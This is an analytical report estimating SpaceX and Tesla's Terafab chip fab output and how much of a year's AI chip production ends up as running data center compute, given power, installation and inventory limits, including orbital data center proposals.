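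Scarcity is a stronger reason to build a fab than saving money. Live in the Future collects price estimates for TSMC's wafers, including $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. At that price, the logic wafers for a gigawatt would cost about $1.8 billion. If Terafab could make wafers at the same cost as TSMC, it would avoid paying TSMC's 68% gross margin. That could save roughly $1.2 billion on a data center that costs around $50 billion.

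According to 华尔街见闻, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, argues instead that suppliers, especially the memory makers, are expanding too slowly for SpaceX's plans. The shortages of 2026 support his argument, and they may explain why the plans for Terafab include so much memory.

Simpler chips for cars and robots can use smaller dies, which have better yields, and ordinary memory instead of HBM. They can also do without the packaging that limits the output of AI accelerators. These differences make each chip easier to produce but a target in gigawatts harder to reach.

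In the comments on Tom's Hardware's article about the Bernstein estimate, one reader objected that Bernstein had treated Terafab like TSMC making Nvidia's chips, although Terafab would make only two specialized designs. Another replied that Tesla's current car hardware draws just 160 W. If a car chip drew that much and had half the area of a Rubin die, a flawless wafer would hold about 120 of them, drawing 19 kW in total. The 30 Rubins on a flawless wafer would draw 69 kW. Terafab could therefore help Tesla a great deal with such chips while adding few gigawatts.

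Chips that tolerate more heat would make each satellite in orbit lighter, but they would reduce the number of wafers needed only if they also drew more power per unit area of silicon. That would raise the output in gigawatts, though computing performance might not rise as much as power, as happens with Rubin's higher power setting. Heat is also a problem for memory, because DRAM loses its data faster when it is hot and has to be refreshed more often.

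Musk says the industry is "getting cleanrooms wrong" and wants to keep wafers in sealed pods so that the room can be less clean. Fabs already use sealed pods to move wafers between machines. But fernandovd cites an estimate by the YouTube channel Anastasi in Tech that wafers spend about 70% of their processing time outside the pods, and at 2 nm a single particle can ruin a circuit.

fernandovd adds that cleanrooms aren't the bottleneck anyway. That seems too dismissive, since TSMC and the memory makers have all run short of cleanroom space. A building that SpaceX could finish a year sooner would be valuable, but it would still need the same lithography tools.

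fernandovd also considers whether computing per watt could rise another 10 to 30 times over a decade. A factory making 30 to 100 GW of chips a year would then provide as much computing as a terawatt of today's chips. As fernandovd points out, this makes the terawatt a measure of computing rather than electric power. SpaceX uses it to mean electric power, and its launch targets depend on that meaning because the satellites have to carry solar panels for every watt.

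The most ambitious version fernandovd considers realistic would reach 50 to 100 GW a year, built up over about a decade. By Patel's recipe, a million wafers a month would supply almost exactly 50 GW a year.

### Learning to run a fab

Tom's Hardware argued in March that Terafab couldn't produce chips with its own process until the 2030s, because a new leading-edge process takes at least five years to develop. Engineers have to tune hundreds of interdependent steps, and a company can license only a small part of the knowledge needed to do so. A month later, Intel joined the project with its 14A process, which should save Terafab most of those years. Terafab would still have to transfer the process to a new plant and raise its yields there. TSMC, which has far more experience, needed almost two years to do that for 3 nm, according to 金融界.

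Intel isn't helping with memory, which makes up 70% of the planned wafers, so fernandovd expected Samsung or Micron to join. Samsung took two decades to bring its DRAM costs to their present level, and HBM is harder to make because the dies must also be stacked.

Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese newcomer, plans to begin mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027 with 6,000 wafers a month and later reach 25,000. At the higher rate, if every wafer carried AI chips, Rapidus would supply the logic for about 5 GW of IT power a year. Terafab's full target is 40 times as many wafers, though most of them are for memory.

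Musk's schedule leaves little time for learning. In October he said that Terafab would reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, less than two years after construction began. A leading-edge fab usually takes more than three years from planning to production. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him calling the schedule "very aggressive", and he told investors that it had "big error bars". Jon Peddie Research had earlier listed the first chips from Grimes County for late 2027, a date that now looks unachievable.

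Equipment makers have started to take Terafab more seriously. Its buyers visited Japan in early November to discuss deliveries, and Tom's Hardware reports that they asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have already sped up their shipments. Douglas Lefever, chief executive of the test equipment maker Advantest, said the project was becoming real and could become a meaningful long-term market. An executive at another large Japanese toolmaker was more guarded, telling Nikkei that Terafab's targets and schedule were completely unlike those of a normal fab.

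Suppliers' interest is good evidence that Terafab will buy equipment but weak evidence that it will reach a terawatt, because a toolmaker can profit from the first phase even if Musk never builds the others.

### What $16.8 billion could buy

SpaceX and Tesla haven't said how many wafers the first phase will process, so its output has to be estimated from its cost. By Patel's recipe and Tom's Hardware's middle values for fab costs, producing chips for a gigawatt of IT power each year requires about $7.6 billion of logic fabs and $1.9 billion of memory fabs, or $9.5 billion before packaging. Bernstein's wafer counts lead to only $3.3 billion, which is probably too low because it leaves out memory.

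These costs fit two of the larger sums given for Terafab. With Musk's reported split, fabs for 100,000 wafers a month would cost about $54 billion. SpaceX's May estimate for the initial phases was $55 billion, and Live in the Future was probably right to pair it with Musk's starting target of 100,000 wafers. Fabs for a million wafers a month would cost about $540 billion, again without packaging. The investor Ron Baron recently put Terafab's eventual cost at $1 trillion, and 金融界 reports that Musk accepted the sum as possible over time. Both the $540 billion and the $1 trillion are much higher than the $119 billion that SpaceX gave in May for all phases, which would pay for roughly 220,000 wafers a month.

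The table shows what the $16.8 billion could buy. The last row is based on jobs instead of cost. Texas expects the first phase to create 3,000 jobs, about as many as TSMC has at its first Arizona fab, which processes 20,000 wafers a month.

| Basis for the first phase | Logic wafers a month | IT power per year | Chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and memory, Patel's recipe | 9,000 | 1.8 GW | 1.1 GW |
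| Logic only, Patel's recipe | 11,000 | 2.2 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Logic and memory, Bernstein's wafer counts | 11,000 | 5.1 GW | 3.2 GW |
| Logic only, sized by 3,000 jobs | 20,000 | 3.9 GW | 2.5 GW |

All four rows assume that the plant runs at full capacity with an experienced chipmaker's yields and makes only data center chips. Making car or robot chips would lower the output in gigawatts, and so would spending part of the money on packaging lines, power plants or buildings for later phases.

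Equipment makers could supply a first phase of this size, since it needs only about six EUV tools. It would produce 1 to 3 GW of chips a year, about 2 to 11% of likely world output in 2028, although the plant probably won't reach full production until after 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, producing a terawatt a year would take 200 to 560 such phases.

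## How much of a year's chip output becomes running compute?

If factories finish 10 GW of AI chips in one year, counting only the chips' rated power, about 8 GW will probably be in service at the end of the following year. Those chips will draw a little under 6 GW on average. Many of the chips not in service will be waiting for a building with enough electricity. Chips are probably still slightly scarcer than power worldwide, but Amazon and Microsoft have both had chips they couldn't plug in, and power could become the scarcer of the two by 2028.

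### From the packaging line to the data center

The table lists the steps from finished wafer to running chip. The first two come before the chip counts toward annual output.

| Step | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and cutting the logic wafer | 1–4 weeks | Some dies don't work |
| Packaging and final testing | About 8 weeks | Under 2% of packages fail |
| Waiting for a buyer | Usually short | Export rules can strand chips for months |
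| Server assembly and shipping | 1–2 months (an assumption) | Other parts arrive late |
| Waiting for a powered building | None to many months | The site has no electricity yet |
| Installation and commissioning | Weeks to six months | About 15% of Blackwell chips need attention |

The times for the first two steps come from Epoch AI, which also examined Nvidia's inventory. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of its inventory was for data center GPUs. If the 700,000 unsold H200s sell for $25,000 each at a 70% gross margin, they would have cost about $5 billion to make, so they probably made up most of the finished GPUs. Nvidia was holding them because they lacked export approval, not because of a shortage of electricity. It seems to ship its other chips quickly.

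Installation time depends heavily on the buyer. SemiAnalysis tests more than 40 cloud companies, and Dylan Patel says some take six months to get new GPUs running while others take far less. About 15% of Blackwells have to come out of their servers after installation. Some only need plugging back in, while others go back to Nvidia or its partners for repair, so these removals mostly delay chips rather than take them out of use permanently.

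Builders are trying to shorten the work by moving it to factories. A crew can install a complete row of racks that arrives with its networking, power and cooling already connected, instead of wiring racks one at a time.

### Chips waiting for power

According to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that the company had enough chips but not enough "warm shells", meaning empty data center buildings with power already connected.

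Amazon now has the same problem. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarizes internal emails that Business Insider obtained. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion every month after that. It was storing some racks in warehouses because the data centers didn't have enough power. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

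At Epoch AI's estimated price of $43,000 per B300, $3 billion buys about 70,000 chips, or 0.1 GW. The racks for August, September and October would contain at most 0.36 GW of chips. If Amazon had installed none of them, 2 to 3% of the world's 2026 output would have sat idle. The true share is lower because complete racks cost more per chip and some went straight into service.

Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached the data center finished. It now stores racks near their destination, which a company spokesperson called "best business practice". *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* attributes the change to fierce competition for Nvidia's chips, which pushes Amazon to secure hardware before it has anywhere to install it. The stored racks are therefore evidence of a shortage of chips as well as of places to install them, since Amazon would have little reason to pay for chips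 now if it expected them to be easy to buy next year.

A count of installed chips would measure the backlog more directly. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*, the Guardian reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed in mid-2026. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate.

### Rated power and actual draw

Chips in service rarely draw their full rated power. A processor often waits for data from memory or from another chip. A training run may stop while engineers replace a failed part, and fewer people use chatbots at night. Operators also keep some machines as spares. Nvidia's plan to fit up to 40% more chips within the same site power supply relies on this unused power.

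The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that AI servers used 95 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 175 in 2026 and 258 in 2027. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average draws of 10.8, 20 and 29.5 GW. These figures exclude cooling, which Gartner counts separately, so they are closest to IT power.

The next table compares Gartner's figures with the rated power of all AI chips sold since 2022. It uses the average of the stock at the start and end of each year, with 15 GW of chips added in 2026.

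| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock, chips alone | 9 GW | 20 GW |
| Average stock, IT power (× 1.74) | 16 GW | 35 GW |
| Average draw of AI servers, from Gartner | 10.8 GW | 20 GW |
| Draw as a share of rated IT power | 69% | 57% |

If Gartner counts network switches elsewhere, the shares rise to 78% and 64%.

The stock includes chips that are in transit, in storage or broken, so these percentages don't measure how heavily the running chips are used. If every chip took three months to enter service, the running chips would have drawn about 86% of their rated power in 2025 and 68% in 2026. The drop could mean that more chips are waiting to enter service, that Gartner's June forecast was too low, or that 15 GW is too high for 2026 sales. Gartner's figures are estimates, not measurements.

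Gartner also estimates data center capacity in gigawatts, which is easy to confuse with average draw. It puts all the world's data centers, not only those for AI, at 104 GW in 2025 and 132 GW in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* explains that these gigawatts measure peak capacity, while the terawatt-hours measure electricity used. All data centers used 447 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 51 GW, or about half of their peak capacity.

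### How fast powered sites open

The largest AI data centers are growing slightly faster than world chip output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. In November 2026 the three largest sites were Amazon's New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

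The 15 GW of chips expected in 2026 need about 26 GW of IT power. They would fill 25 sites as large as New Carlisle, or one every two weeks. The next table lists the five sites that Epoch AI expects to be largest once construction is complete.

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
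| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together they total 9.1 GW, enough for about four months of chip output at the 2026 rate. Most chips have to go to smaller sites or to older ones with spare power.

If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.1 GW by the middle of 2028, compared with the 2.3 GW planned for Wisconsin. This gap doesn't prove growth will slow, because Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, so one started in early 2027 could still open by the end of 2028.

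Epoch AI also publishes the dates when individual sites opened or should open. Its June 2026 entries add up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and 13 million at the end of 2026. Of that 13 million, about 8 million were open by mid-June and the rest were forecasts. The world's stock of AI chips should also roughly triple in 2026, from about 15 million H100-equivalents, so capacity at the big sites is growing about as fast as the stock.

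Some of those forecasts have already come true. The June data projected that by November 1 New Carlisle would reach 820,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene one million, and Epoch AI's November figures show both at those levels. But these are the industry's best-run projects. Only half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had broken ground by October, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). Companies that have never built a data center account for almost half of the planned American capacity. One of them, SB Energy, has contracts for 8.8 GW but no data center in operation.

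Gartner's figures for worldwide capacity rise by 28 GW in 2026, with little growth in electricity use by conventional servers. If chips take five months to enter service, those that start running in 2026 are the ones sold between August 2025 and July 2026. They total about 11 GW, or 26 to 28 GW at facility level. If both estimates are right, this year's new capacity is almost exactly enough for the new chips.

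That balance may not last. Gartner expects 290 GW of capacity in 2030, an average increase of about 40 GW a year, while the chips made in 2028 alone will probably need 60 to 90 GW. Unless builders add capacity much faster than Gartner expects, there won't be enough to run a large share of the chips.

### What a gigawatt costs

A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $50 billion, including the chips, according to Dylan Patel in March 2026. That is probably already too low for the newest hardware. Nvidia says it earns about $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, which would leave only $10 billion for the building, the power supply and everything from other vendors. Crusoe's estimate of $59 billion, which includes a power plant, may be closer for a Rubin site.

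At $50 billion per gigawatt of IT power, putting the world's 2026 output into service would cost $1.1 to $1.5 trillion. Patel put this year's spending across the supply chain at around a trillion dollars. Some of that is for later years, such as deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, so a shortage of money could also delay some chips.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running AI chips. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and doubling the price of power would add only ten cents. Dwarkesh Patel put an efficient gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt, or $1.5 billion per gigawatt, and Dylan Patel replied that data centers could afford alternatives costing up to $3,500 per kilowatt. Delay costs far more. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes a tenth of its life, or $5 billion per gigawatt.

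### Whether chips or power is scarcer

Dylan Patel argued in March that chips were the biggest bottleneck and that American companies could solve the power problem. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but he counts 16 suppliers of gas-powered generating equipment, including makers of ship engines and fuel cells. These suppliers have orders from data centers for hundreds of gigawatts. He also thinks batteries could free as much as a fifth of the American grid's capacity, about 200 GW, which sits idle except on the hottest days, though he admits that regulation would make this difficult.

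Epoch AI took a similar position in December 2025. Its *AI energy use* lists an essay arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. TSMC's shortages also support this view, since TSMC wouldn't be turning away orders if its customers had nowhere to put more chips.

Newer evidence suggests instead that power and data center space limit how many chips can run. Bryant quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect American data centers to lack about a third of the electricity needed for the chips sold through 2028. Gartner also says that power now constrains AI capacity. Amazon had planned to end its capacity shortage before 2027, but now expects demand to exceed capacity that year.

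Labor may be harder to expand than generating equipment. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in the interview that Abilene had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW. At that rate, building 35 GW at once would take nearly 150,000 people. Amazon is paying for worker housing in West Texas because it can't find enough plumbers and electricians nearby. Bryant reports that top electricians earn $750,000.

龙 reports that renting a B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October, 40% more than in January. Rental prices show that running chips are scarce, but they don't identify the cause, because a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise them.

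The evidence suggests that chip supply is a slightly tighter limit than power in 2026. Known chip stockpiles are small compared with world output, and buyers still compete for every chip that TSMC can package. Power has been the tighter limit at some Amazon and Microsoft sites, and if Morgan Stanley is right about the next two years, power will also be the tighter limit for the United States as a whole.

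### Launching the chips into orbit

SpaceX wants to avoid the power shortage on Earth by putting solar-powered data centers in orbit. At its planned 100 kW per metric ton, adding 100 GW a year would mean launching a million tons a year, about 450 times the roughly 2,213 tons it launched in 2025. Reaching that rate by 2030 would require more than tripling the launched mass every year for five years. If each Starship carried 100 tons, SpaceX would need 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

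If everything SpaceX launched in 2025 had been computing satellites, they would have carried 0.22 GW, less than 2% of the IT power needed for the AI chips sold that year.

Heat is the main technical objection to running AI chips on satellites. Dylan Patel says AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon. On Earth, better liquid cooling could allow two watts, which might produce 20% more computing from each wafer. Removing that much heat from such a small area is harder on a satellite.

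Dwarkesh Patel replied that a hot surface radiates heat much faster than a cool one. Each side of an ideal panel radiates σT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is the panel's temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 700 W at 60°C (333 K) and 980 W at 90°C. Ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth, 100 GW of computing would need 72 square kilometers of two-sided panels at 60°C, or 51 at 90°C.

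Dylan Patel answered that doubling the power makes the chip denser, not hotter. His objection is about moving heat from the silicon into the coolant, while the formula covers moving heat from the panels into space. Terafab's hotter-running D3 chip would help only with moving heat from the panels into space.

Repairs and networking are also harder in orbit. Operators would have to test the chips on Earth, take the systems apart, launch them and start them again, which Patel thinks could add six months. Musk argues that chips seldom fail once they have passed an initial testing period. The satellites also need fast links to each other, because large models run on many chips at once. Starlink satellites exchange about 100 gigabits a second, while Patel notes that data centers provide several times that for each chip in a rack of 72.

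Putting data centers in orbit would help most if the world had plenty of chips and too little power. While chip supply is the tighter limit, each chip launched could have started work sooner on the ground. Patel expects orbital data centers to make sense eventually, but not this decade.

### From 10 GW of chips to running compute

Suppose factories finish 10 GW of chips at a steady rate during 2026, and each chip takes five months to be sold, assembled, shipped and installed. On December 31, 2026, only the 5.8 GW finished by the end of July is in service. By the end of 2027, the only chips from 2026 not in service are those with a lasting problem.

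The table shows how much would be running then under three sets of assumptions, all at chip level. Each percentage applies to what remains after the previous step.

| Step | Few problems | Middle case | Severe power shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Still unsold | 2%, leaving 9.8 GW | 5%, leaving 9.5 GW | 8%, leaving 9.2 GW |
| Sold but without power | 3%, leaving 9.5 GW | 10%, leaving 8.6 GW | 33%, leaving 6.2 GW |
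| Broken or kept as spares | 2%, leaving 9.3 GW | 3%, leaving 8.3 GW | 5%, leaving 5.9 GW |
| Average draw | 80%, or 7.5 GW | 70%, or 5.8 GW | 60%, or 3.5 GW |

The unsold share in the middle case is slightly lower than in 2025, when Nvidia's H200s made up about 6% of world production. The 33% comes from Morgan Stanley's forecast for the United States, applied here to the whole world. The 10% is a judgment between that forecast and the few percent that Amazon's racks represent. The broken or spare share is a guess, since most Blackwells removed from their servers eventually go back in.

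In the middle case, the 8.3 GW of chips in service need 14.4 GW of IT power and about 20 GW of total facility power. If cooling power falls in proportion to the chips' actual draw, the data centers use 14 GW on average, or about 124 terawatt-hours a year. The chips in service would provide as much computing capacity as 15 million H100s if they were B300s, or about 32 million if they were Rubins.
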